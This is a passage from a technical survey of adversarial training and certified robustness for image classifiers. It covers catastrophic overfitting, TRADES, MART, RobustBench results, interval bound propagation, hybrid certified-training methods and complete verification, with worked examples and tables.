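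Small changes to the recipe eliminate its robustness. Without the random start, the network had a clean accuracy of 85.2% but a robust accuracy of 0.00%. Robust accuracy was also 0.00% with the random start and a step of 2ε. Wong and colleagues called this failure catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero partway through training. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a case in which accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around the 23rd pass over the data. Accuracy under the single-step attack used in training rose from 43.5% to 86.7% at the same time, so a developer who monitored only that attack would have seen an improvement.

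The one-input network from the previous section shows how this can happen. At δ = 0 the margin decreases as δ increases, so a single full step lands at δ = 1. The margin there is 0.7, the same as for the unaltered input, so the attack seems to do no harm. But the margin is only 0.2 at δ = 0.5 and −0.1 at δ = −1. Training can therefore lower the single-step loss by making the network's output curve until the gradient at the starting point no longer predicts the margin a full step away.

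Researchers disagreed about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought that training examples had to cover the whole perturbation set, whereas a single step from the unaltered input changes every number by exactly ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD change to the limits, −ε or ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training, so variety was not what mattered. They proposed that the random start helps because it makes the changes shorter. After a random start and a step of size α, the average squared change to each number is

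ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

For α = 1.25ε, the formula gives about 0.79ε², which corresponds to a typical change of 0.89ε, or about 7/255 when ε = 8/255. The network is closer to linear over this shorter distance, so a single step is more accurate. For α = 2ε, the formula gives ε², so the random start no longer shortens the perturbation. This is consistent with the collapse that Wong and colleagues saw with that step size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion dropped the random start and used a step of 7/255. With early stopping, robust accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for the random start.

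The random start only postpones the problem. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, it worked up to a budget of 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that the random start delayed the collapse from the 20th pass to the 70th. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, penalises low cosine similarity between the loss gradient at an input and the gradient at a random point nearby. The similarity is one when the loss is linear within the budget, and in that case a single step finds the exact maximum. GradAlign prevented the collapse at larger budgets too, but it requires extra gradient computations in every update.

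Newer single-step methods have also remained robust at larger budgets. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tested several at 12/255 with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Two recent methods had robust accuracies of 30.2% and 32.1%, while training gave 0.00% both with and without the random start. The collapsed network without the random start had the highest clean accuracy of the four, at 80.2%, so clean accuracy can't be used to detect the collapse either. A developer can detect it by running multi-step PGD on a small batch during training, and then keep the version from just before the collapse. Wong and colleagues did this for the recipe without a random start and got a robust accuracy of 38.9%.

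When single-step training works, it can produce networks as robust as those trained with PGD. Wong and colleagues trained small MNIST networks both ways at a budget of 0.3, then used an optimisation program to compute their exact worst-case accuracy at a budget of 0.1. It was 96.8% for single-step training and 96.7% for PGD. These figures are certified, but the certification comes from checking the finished networks, not from the training. The same computation at the training budget of 0.3 was too large to complete.

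### TRADES and its theorem

TRADES keeps the multi-step search and changes the loss. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, train the network to minimise

E[ CE(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

CE is the usual cross-entropy loss on the unaltered input. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another and is zero only when they are the same. The cross-entropy term rewards correct answers, and the divergence term rewards answers that stay the same under attack. TRADES starts the search for δ from x plus a little random noise, because the divergence is at its minimum at x itself and its gradient there is zero. TRADES needs slightly more compute than PGD training with the same number of steps, because each update also uses the loss on unaltered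 inputs.

The design follows from splitting robust error into two parts: inputs the classifier gets wrong without any attack, and inputs it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed change to push them across. Reducing one part can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the correct label alternates between intervals of width ε. A classifier that labels every unaltered input correctly is vulnerable on all of them, because an attacker can push each one into a neighbouring interval. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

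β sets the balance between the two parts. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased a network's robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced its clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

The theorem behind TRADES covers problems with two labels, +1 and −1, where the sign of the score f(x) is the answer. A surrogate loss φ stands in for the error count, which is hard to optimise directly. One choice is the hinge loss, φ(z) = max(1 − z, 0), for which the theorem takes this form for any λ > 0:

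robust error − R* ≤ (E[φ(f(x)y)] − L*) + E[ max over δ in S of φ(f(x) f(x + δ)/λ) ]

R* is the lowest clean error that any classifier could achieve, L* is the lowest possible average surrogate loss, and 1/λ corresponds to β. If an allowed change flips the answer, the product f(x) f(x + δ) is zero or negative, so the hinge loss in the last term is at least 1. The average of this loss is therefore at least the share of inputs whose answer the attacker can flip.

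This inequality bounds the error over the whole source of data, but using it to support a population claim requires the exact inner maximum. Suppose the data for the one-input network consist of a single input with label +1, so that the network's score equals its margin. R* and L* are both zero, and the clean term is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. With λ = 0.1, the exact maximum is at δ = −1, where the last term is 1 + 0.7 × 0.1/0.1 = 1.7. The bound is then 2.0, which is correct but uninformative, since the robust error is 1. If the search stops at δ = 0.5, the last term is max(1 − 0.7 × 0.2/0.1, 0) = 0, and the computed value is 0.3, far below the robust error.

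Training also departs from the theorem by averaging over a finite training set, and Zhang and colleagues left the extension to finite samples for later work. They describe both the multiclass version and the approximate search as heuristics. When they tested the inequality on classifying handwritten 1s and 3s, its two sides differed by less than 0.007. But they estimated the inner maximum with 20-step PGD, so the test could not reveal anything that PGD misses.

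That weakness matters in practice. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the same network on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds:

| Run | Clean accuracy | Under 10-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% |

The unstable run looked better on both figures that a developer would normally monitor, but it was only about half as robust. With β = 3 and batches of 256 images, seven of ten runs were unstable. Raising β to 6 or the batch size to 512 reduced this to none in ten. Li and colleagues attribute the instability to gradient masking. They suggest that because TRADES compares one prediction with another instead of with the label, training can lower the divergence by making the search fail. In some passes the network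 did better on the altered training images than on the originals. As a warning sign, they use Wang and colleagues' convergence measure c, described in the previous section, which rises sharply when the search fails.

### MART

MART, or misclassification-aware adversarial training, pays more attention to inputs that the network already gets wrong. Such inputs have no correct prediction for an attacker to overturn, and asking for a stable answer on them means something different from protecting a correct one. The search is ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy loss, but the weight update lowers

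BCE(f(x + δ), y) + λ · KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) · (1 − p)

where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label of the unaltered input. An image with p = 0.9 contributes a tenth of its divergence, and one with p = 0.2 contributes four fifths. BCE is cross-entropy with an added penalty for putting a high probability on any single wrong label. As Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, both TRADES and MART use clean and adversarial inputs in the weight update. Their costs are similar too.

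The original MART model has a robust accuracy of 56.3% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. This is about three points above the original TRADES model, but the MART model used extra training data. An earlier model with the same architecture, also trained with extra data, reached 59.5%. These entries do not isolate the effect of MART's loss. MART's search for adversarial examples is also inexact, so MART supports the same kind of claim as PGD training.

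### Why one norm and budget say little about another

Each of these methods trains against one perturbation set. For CIFAR-10, the two common choices are an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and neither set contains the other. An attacker with the ℓ2 budget can change a single colour value by 0.5, or about 128/255, which is sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. The ℓ∞ budget allows all 3,072 values to change by 8/255 at once, for an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. Even perfect robustness at ℓ∞ 8/255 implies robustness only up to an ℓ2 budget of 8/255, or 0.031. Perfect robustness at ℓ2 0.5 implies robustness only up to an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255.

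ℓ∞ training may not favor the classifier with better ℓ2 robustness, even when the classifiers are linear. Take two linear classifiers with 100 inputs each, one with a single weight of 10 and the rest zero, the other with every weight equal to 0.1. In both, the absolute weights sum to 10. If both give an input a score of 1, an ℓ∞ attacker needs a budget of 0.1 to flip either answer. An ℓ2 attacker also needs 0.1 for the first classifier, but 1.0 for the second. The ℓ∞ adversarial loss on this input is the same for both classifiers, although their ℓ2 robustness differs tenfold.

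Real networks also show large gaps. Talluri tested ten leading ℓ∞ models from RobustBench under several norms and found a worst-case gap that averaged 23.5 percentage points. Robust accuracy also changes with the budget, even when the norm stays the same. The MNIST network that Wong and colleagues trained with PGD at a budget of 0.3 had robust accuracy of 97.7% at 0.1 and 89.9% at 0.3.

Researchers have built separate versions of PGD training and TRADES for attackers who may change a few pixels by any amount. The attacks used to test them are still improving. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduced an attack that broke 455 CIFAR-10 inputs that an established set of sparse attacks had missed, but it missed 263 that the established set broke. Tests can also miss weaknesses when the perturbation set is not defined by a norm. Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks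 on photographs overlaid with geometric masks, and the resulting robustness carried over to masks with other structures but not to masks with other colours.

A developer can train against several norms at once by running one PGD search per norm and training on the worst input found, or on all of them. Wong and colleagues point to two early papers that do this, by Tramèr and Boneh and by Maini, Wong and Kolter, both from 2019. With three norms, the searches take three times as much computation as with one. Maini and colleagues instead use a single search that tries one step for each norm and keeps the step that raises the loss most. Either way, the perturbation set is the union of the chosen sets, so each change must fit entirely within one of them. An attacker who adds an ℓ2 change to an ℓ∞ change can leave the union and produce an input that the training has not covered.

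### Training on generated images

Theory from Schmidt et al. and experiments from Rice et al. suggest that more data would help robustness carry over to new inputs. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers now generate more with diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images. The training algorithm stays the same, and each batch mixes generated images with real ones.

In the RobustBench entries for WideResNet-70-16, a large architecture, robust accuracy rose from 57.1% without extra data to 64.2% with a million generated images and 66.1% with 100 million. In 2023, it reached 70.7% with 50 million images from a better generator. Other details of the training changed too, but the last increase suggests that the quality of the images matters as well as their number.

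Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), varied the mixture while keeping the rest fixed. They trained a vision transformer, an architecture that needs a lot of data, and tested it with 40-step PGD:

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
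| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Generated data improved both clean and robust accuracy, unlike a higher β in TRADES. Wu and colleagues also kept the last version of each network rather than an earlier one, which suggests that robust overfitting was no longer a serious problem.

Training can require a lot of computation. Their best network, a bigger transformer, trained for 10,000 passes on a cluster of Google's TPU v4 chips. If each pass covers 50,000 images, their reported speed implies about 43 hours of training. Wong and colleagues needed 12 minutes on one graphics card.

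More data may not remove the remaining errors. According to Zimmerli and colleagues, a scaling study on CIFAR-10 found that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, partly because some images altered within the budget also fool people. The original labels of those images are no longer clearly right.

If a model is trained on generated data, a procedure claim must also include the generator and the images it learned from, since both are part of the training procedure. If those images included test images, accuracy on the test set would no longer be a fair measure.

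### Where results stand

These RobustBench entries for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 show the best known robust accuracy, meaning the lowest figure that any recorded attack has produced:

| Model | Data beyond the training set | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step (Wong and colleagues) | None | 83.3% | 43.2% |
| Single-step with GradAlign | None | 79.8% | 43.9% |
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
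| TRADES | None | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| PGD training with early stopping (Rice and colleagues) | None | 85.3% | 53.4% |
| MART | Extra data | 87.5% | 56.3% |
| Current leader, WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated images | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Architectures differ between rows, and the TRADES entry uses a slightly smaller perturbation budget, 0.031. Even so, TRADES and early-stopped PGD training perform almost equally well, as Rice and colleagues found.

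MeanSparse takes the current leader and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. Its robust accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a later attack reduced this to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the network without the addition. The later attack replaced the added operation with a smoother approximation when computing gradients. Some accounts still use the higher figure, including *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which lists MeanSparse as the most robust model, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%.

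The apparent gain also disappeared in two other cases. On another CIFAR-10 network, MeanSparse seemed to raise robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the re-evaluation lowered the figure to 68.94%. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lowered its figure for MeanSparse from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the 42.66% of the network it builds on. RobustBench invites such re-evaluations because developers may otherwise tune defences to AutoAttack.

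Weaker attacks can exaggerate a new method's gains even more. Gonçalves and colleagues combined PGD training on CIFAR-10 with a module that rescales the network's internal activations. The module raised robust accuracy by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD, but by only 3.0 points under AutoAttack.

The leaderboard is also somewhat out of date, since its newest model is from 2024. It omits the large transformer of Wu and colleagues, whose clean accuracy of 95.8% and AutoAttack accuracy of 75.0% both exceed the current leader's. The 75.0% was measured with AutoAttack, like the original MeanSparse figure, but it does not depend on an added operation like MeanSparse.

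### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report clean accuracy without saying what an ordinary network would achieve. Bunzel filled this gap for 186 robust models from RobustBench by comparing each with an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Robust models | All matches | Exact matches only |
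|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Of the 184 models with a match, 94 have only an approximate one. For example, Bunzel compared WideResNet-70-16 with the smaller WideResNet-40-8. The comparison may also understate how much accuracy adversarial training loses for models trained on generated images, because the ordinary networks were trained without those images.

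Whether the loss of clean accuracy is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. The ordinary network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 94.8% and a robust accuracy of zero. If an attacker alters a share q of all inputs, the network's overall accuracy is 94.8% × (1 − q). The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues does better only when q exceeds about 15%. For the current RobustBench leader, the threshold is about 1.5%. A spam filter or malware detector may well face attacks more often than that, but the calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that the attacker stays within the budget.

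The table below compares the variants with standard PGD training. A developer can make a procedure claim for any of them.

| Variant | Perturbation set | Attack during training | Claim about the finished model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | One norm and budget | Usually 7 to 10 steps on the loss | Attack-tested | About 8 to 11 times ordinary training |
| Single-step training | One norm and budget, with more risk of collapse at larger budgets | One step, usually from a random start | Attack-tested, provided the test uses a multi-step attack | About twice ordinary training |
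| TRADES | One norm and budget | About 10 steps on the divergence | Attack-tested; its theorem would support a population claim only with the exact maximum | Slightly more than PGD training |
| MART | One norm and budget | About 10 steps on the loss | Attack-tested | Slightly more than PGD training |
| Several norms | Union of the chosen sets | One search per norm, or one search that chooses between norms | Attack-tested, for each norm and for the union | Grows with the number of norms |
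| Generated data | That of the variant it is added to | That of the variant it is added to | Attack-tested | Same per update, but often many more updates, plus the generator |

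## Training on bounds that no attack can exceed

The variants in the table above all train on inputs found by a search, which may miss worse ones. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten eight. PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts found no perturbation within a budget of 0.1 that changed the network's classification, but an exhaustive search found one that made the network classify the digit as a two. Certified training instead calculates an upper bound on the worst-case loss over the whole perturbation set and trains the network to lower that bound. The bound may be far above the true worst-case loss, but no attack within the budget can cause a loss that exceeds it.

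### Interval bound propagation

The simplest calculation of this kind is interval bound propagation (IBP), which follows a box of possible values through the network. At the start, the box is centred on the input x and has a half-width of ε in every direction. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b and applies an activation such as relu. IBP updates the box in three steps:

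1. The new centre is W · centre + b. For the first layer, this is Wx + b.
2. The new half-width is |W| · half-width, where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. For the first layer, this is |W|ε.
3. The activation acts on both ends of each interval, centre − half-width and centre + half-width. Because relu never decreases, the results are the ends of the new interval.

The second step uses the same arithmetic as for the linear classifier, where an attacker could lower the score by at most ε‖w‖₁. At the last layer, Gowal and colleagues bound the margins between the correct class and the others directly, which gives a tighter result than bounding each class's score separately. If every margin has a positive lower bound, the input has a certificate.

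The one-input network from earlier has the margin m(δ) = 0.7 − δ + 2·relu(δ − 0.5) − 3.6·relu(−0.5 − δ). At ε = 0.6, the inputs to both relu units have centre −0.5 and half-width 0.6, so they range from −1.1 to 0.1, and the outputs range from 0 to 0.1. The table shows the ranges for two budgets:

| Quantity | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| −δ | −0.4 to 0.4 | −0.6 to 0.6 |
| relu(δ − 0.5) | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |
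| relu(−0.5 − δ) | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |
| IBP lower bound on the margin | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 | 0.7 − 0.6 + 2 × 0 − 3.6 × 0.1 = −0.26 |
| True minimum of the margin | 0.3 | 0.2 |

At ε = 0.4 the bound is positive, so the input is certified. The bound is negative at ε = 0.6, so the input is not certified, even though the network is still right for every allowed change. A margin of −0.26 would require δ to be 0.6 in one term and −0.6 in another. IBP bounds each term separately, without accounting for their dependence on the same δ. In a deep network, this error builds up from layer to layer.

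### What a network learns from the bound

To train on the bound, the developer puts the worst-case margins into the usual cross-entropy loss. At ε = 0.6, this gives the one-input network a loss of 0.83, while its true worst-case loss is 0.60.

Training on the bound can correct a weakness that the attack missed. At ε = 1, the search that stopped at δ = 0.5 gave no gradient to the coefficient 3.6, which causes the adversarial example at δ = −1. The IBP bound at ε = 1 does depend on that coefficient, although its value, 0.7 − 1 − 3.6 × 0.5 = −2.1, is well below the true minimum of −0.1. Suppose training reduces the coefficient from 3.6 to 0.4, and that of −δ from 1 to 0.4. The bound becomes 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the input is certified. The true minimum is now 0.5, so the gap between it and the bound has shrunk from 2.0 to 0.4.

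Real networks adapt in the same way. Gowal and colleagues compared the IBP bounds of their IBP-trained networks with those from a much slower exact solver. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP alone certified 31.6% of test images and the solver 32.0%. The gap was larger at 2/255, where IBP certified 44.1% and the solver 50.0%.

Training on the bound lowers clean accuracy because it penalises large weights even where no attacker could exploit them. On a version of ImageNet with smaller images, ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of 51.2%. IBP training at a budget of only 1/255 gave 16.0%, with 6.1% of images certified.

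IBP training is also unstable if it starts at the full budget, so Gowal and colleagues raised ε gradually from zero and shifted weight in the loss from clean inputs towards the bound until the two were weighted equally. Computing the bounds takes only about as much computation as two forward passes. For a small MNIST network, one pass over the data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with 7-step PGD.

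### Tighter bounds that train worse

Certified training predates IBP. Earlier in 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on a bound from semidefinite programming, and Wong and Kolter trained them on a bound from linear programming. Wong and Kolter used the dual of the linear program, in which every feasible solution gives a valid bound, so training never has to solve the program exactly.

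Such linear relaxations keep track of how each unit depends on the input. If a relu's input can have either sign, they enclose its bent graph between straight lines. In the one-input network at ε = 0.6, the input z of the second relu lies between −1.1 and 0.1, and over that range relu(z) is at most (z + 1.1)/12. Substituting z = −0.5 − δ, and using zero as the lower line for the other relu, gives

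m(δ) ≥ 0.7 − δ − 3.6 · (0.6 − δ)/12 = 0.52 − 0.7δ

The lowest value of this line is 0.10, at δ = 0.6, so the linear relaxation certifies the input that IBP could not.

According to *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), the extra precision of linear relaxations requires a lot of memory and can make training hundreds of times slower. On the small MNIST network, an improved version of Wong and Kolter's method took two minutes per pass. Gowal and colleagues still got better results with IBP in most settings. On CIFAR-10, IBP raised certified accuracy from 21.8% to 32.0% at 8/255, although the linear method did better at 2/255.

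The 2019 paper introduced a compromise called CROWN-IBP. It bounds the intermediate layers with IBP, which takes little compute, and applies a linear relaxation called CROWN only to the final output. Training can shift gradually from these tighter bounds to pure IBP.

Computing time does not fully explain why IBP does so well. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations and certified each result at a budget of 0.3. They measured tightness by how much each relaxation could certify on an ordinarily trained network:

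| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, without the shift to IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (equivalent to Wong and Kolter's) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The loosest relaxation gave the best network, but Jovanović and colleagues proved that, with a perfect optimiser, a relaxation would do at least as well as any strictly looser one. For example, hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so it can certify any weights that IBP can, and its best achievable result is at least as good. The worse results with tighter bounds must therefore come from how gradient descent optimises them.

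Jovanović and colleagues identified two causes. The first is that some relaxations, including CROWN and hBox, make the loss discontinuous. CROWN's lower line for a relu with input z is zero if the range of z extends at least as far below zero as above it, and z otherwise. If a tiny weight update widens that range from [−1, 0.99] to [−1, 1.01], the lower bound on the relu's output drops from 0 to −1, and the gradient before the update does not reflect this drop. The second cause is sensitivity. The slopes of the relaxation lines depend on the weights of earlier layers, which can make the bound such a complicated function of the weights that the gradient poorly predicts how a step will change it. IBP bounds are continuous and much less sensitive. When the researchers modified relaxations to improve one property, they often made another worse.

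Although IBP's bounds are loose, Jovanović and colleagues cite a 2020 proof that networks certifiable with IBP can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. But networks trained with tighter relaxations may represent functions more efficiently, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) points to recent attempts to overcome the optimisation problems of these relaxations. IBP may therefore lose its advantage if optimisers improve.

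### Mixing the bound with an attack

Networks trained only on IBP bounds are easy to certify but inaccurate, while attack-trained networks are more accurate but very hard to certify. The leading methods for standard ReLU networks combine the two. In SABR, which Müller and colleagues published in 2023, an attack first finds a bad input. IBP then propagates a small box around that input in place of the whole perturbation set. MTL-IBP, which De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, averages two losses:

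α · (IBP bound on the loss) + (1 − α) · (loss under attack)

Setting α = 1 gives pure IBP training and α = 0 gives attack-based training. On CIFAR-10, the best trade-offs had α between 0.001 and 0.01 at a budget of 2/255, and around 0.5 at 8/255.

This average is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The average and the true worst case both lie between the loss under attack and the IBP bound, and either can be larger. For the one-input network at ε = 1, the loss is 0.60 at the point where the attack stops, the true worst case is 0.74 and the IBP bound is 2.22. With α = 0.01, the average is 0.61, below the true worst case. It exceeds the true worst case only if α is above about 0.09, and nobody can compute that threshold for a large network. SABR's loss is not an upper bound either, because its small box leaves out most of the perturbation set.

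The mixture works mainly as an adjustable way to keep the network easy to verify, and less as an estimate of the true worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues tested how closely it matches the worst case on held-out CIFAR-10 images, using a slow verifier to get a much tighter bound. At 2/255, the networks with the best combination of clean and worst-case loss had training losses above that tighter bound. At 8/255, the best networks had training losses below it.

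A low training loss from SABR or MTL-IBP thus does not prove that the network is robust, even on the training inputs. Certifying robustness requires running a verifier on the trained network.

### Complete and incomplete verification

An incomplete verifier, such as IBP or CROWN, computes a bound once and either proves the input robust or reaches no conclusion. A complete verifier always reaches an answer given enough time. The leading complete verifiers use branch and bound, which splits an undecided problem into cases and bounds each one, while attacks search for a counterexample.

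The bound for the one-input network at ε = 0.6 was −0.26 over the whole interval, and only one split is needed to certify the input. The second relu is on when δ is between −0.6 and −0.5, and off when δ is between −0.5 and 0.6. In the first case, the IBP bound is 0.7 + 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.84. In the second, the relu contributes nothing and the bound is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.10. Both bounds are positive, so the input is certified.

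Once every relu is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and its worst case can be computed exactly, so the process always ends. But a network with k undecided relus has up to 2ᵏ combinations, and no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that deciding whether an adversarial example exists is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed example by running the network on it, but finding one, or proving that none exists, is in general as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient method.

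NP-completeness describes the worst case, and training can make a network easier to verify. An early method by Xiao and colleagues penalised undecided ReLUs during attack-based training so that an exact solver would have fewer cases to consider. IBP-based training has a similar effect. Without such training, verification usually fails on all but small networks. De Palma ran branch and bound on an attack-trained CIFAR-10 network for up to ten minutes per image. At 2/255, the network resisted AutoAttack on 73.3% of test images, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500. It left most of the others unresolved, so they do not necessarily have adversarial examples.

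The choice of verifier matters most at small budgets. For the MTL-IBP networks of De Palma and colleagues, incomplete verification certified 51.4% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, and branch and bound certified 63.2%. At 8/255, the figures were 34.6% and 35.4%. Certified accuracy also depends on the time limit, because an image counts as uncertified when the verifier runs out of time.

### Checking a certificate from the weights

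A certificate depends only on the network, the input, the label and the perturbation set. An auditor who has these can rerun the verifier without the training data, the training code or the developer's records. A positive bound is valid even if the developer lied about how they trained the network, provided the verifier is sound and rounding errors do not affect the result. Proof that a developer used IBP training does not certify the network's prediction on any input.

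The auditor must check the network exactly as deployed, including the averages that its batch normalisation layers use. Kaulen and colleagues note that certified training methods compute these averages in different ways, some from clean inputs only and others from both clean and altered inputs. Changing the averages changes the function the network computes, so the certificates may no longer hold.

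Certificates can also be useful after deployment. Suppose an operator receives an image that someone may have altered by up to ε, and proves that the network gives the same answer everywhere within ε of it. The unaltered image lies in that region, so the alteration did not change the prediction, although the prediction may still be wrong. This check takes about two extra forward passes with IBP, but may take minutes with branch and bound.

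### How much certified training achieves

Until recently it was hard to tell which certified training method was best. Each can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, but papers usually reported one network per method, often with hand-tuned settings. Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared whole ranges of trade-offs for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, using the same seven-layer convolutional network for each.

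For each method and benchmark, an automatic search tried 300 combinations of settings, in three runs of 100. The settings included the learning rate, the training budget, the strength of the attack and the weight of each part of the loss. The search used incomplete verifiers because complete verification of every network would have taken too long. The researchers then selected the networks that no other network beat on both clean and certified accuracy, and ran a complete verifier on them with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

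The table shows the two ends of the resulting range for each method. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy:

| Benchmark and ℓ∞ budget | Method | Network with the highest clean accuracy | Network with the highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 75.3% / 54.3% | 69.2% / 56.0% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 79.5% / 54.1% | 76.3% / 60.9% |
| | SABR | 83.1% / 60.0% | 79.9% / 64.5% |
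| | MTL-IBP | 81.5% / 62.8% | 79.1% / 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 62.2% / 28.3% | 51.0% / 35.4% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 61.4% / 28.7% | 49.7% / 34.8% |
| | SABR | 59.1% / 28.7% | 54.9% / 35.0% |
| | MTL-IBP | 58.8% / 32.6% | 51.9% / 35.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | IBP | 34.2% / 20.8% | 31.9% / 21.8% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 32.4% / 20.7% | 30.8% / 22.2% |
| | SABR | 42.3% / 23.1% | 40.6% / 28.9% |
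| | MTL-IBP | 39.8% / 30.5% | 39.8% / 30.7% |

At the two smaller budgets, SABR and MTL-IBP clearly outperform the older methods. SABR has the highest clean accuracy and MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, though MTL-IBP's lead on CIFAR-10 is tiny.

Progress has stalled at 8/255. Gowal and colleagues certified 32.0% of CIFAR-10 test images with IBP in 2018. Eight years later, well-tuned IBP reaches 35.4% and the best of the newer methods 35.7%. This 0.3-point gap is within the variation between random seeds, for which Kaulen and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points. IBP and CROWN-IBP even had the highest certified accuracy among networks with high clean accuracy.

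Much of the apparent progress since IBP came from poor tuning of the older methods. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP originally reached 71.5% clean and 54.0% certified accuracy, and the new search found a network with 76.8% and 59.9%. IBP and CROWN-IBP improved when training kept more weight on the loss on clean inputs, a term some later papers had dropped. Newer methods improved too. On Tiny ImageNet, SABR rose from 28.9% to 40.6% clean accuracy and from 20.5% to 28.9% certified accuracy. The improved SABR network was trained at 1.8 times the budget at which it was certified, so the training budget in a procedure claim need not match the budget of the certificates.

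These figures still overestimate performance on new images, because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their results on the test images. They followed this common practice to keep their figures comparable with earlier ones. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments and chose settings on a held-out fifth of the training images instead, the resulting networks were always worse at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. They conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated performance. Some of the gap may arise because holding out images leaves fewer for training.

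Each certificate holds even if the developer tuned the network on test images, because it doesn't depend on how the network was chosen. But, as with early stopping, the simple sampling bound can then no longer be used to generalize from certified accuracy on those images to the population they came from.

Complete verification sometimes took more computing time than the search for settings. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it took 1,311 hours for the selected MTL-IBP networks and 1,585 hours for the SABR networks, or roughly 130 to 145 hours per network on a machine with one high-end graphics card. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced the totals to 208 and 227 hours and hardly changed the comparison between methods. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend developing networks that can be verified quickly, instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images.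 Faster verification would also help auditors, who have to repeat the work to check a developer's figures.

### Learning from an attack-trained teacher

Two 2026 papers describe attempts to recover some of the lost accuracy through distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher is an attack-trained network, which is accurate but nearly impossible to certify. The student trains on a certified loss while also learning to match the teacher.

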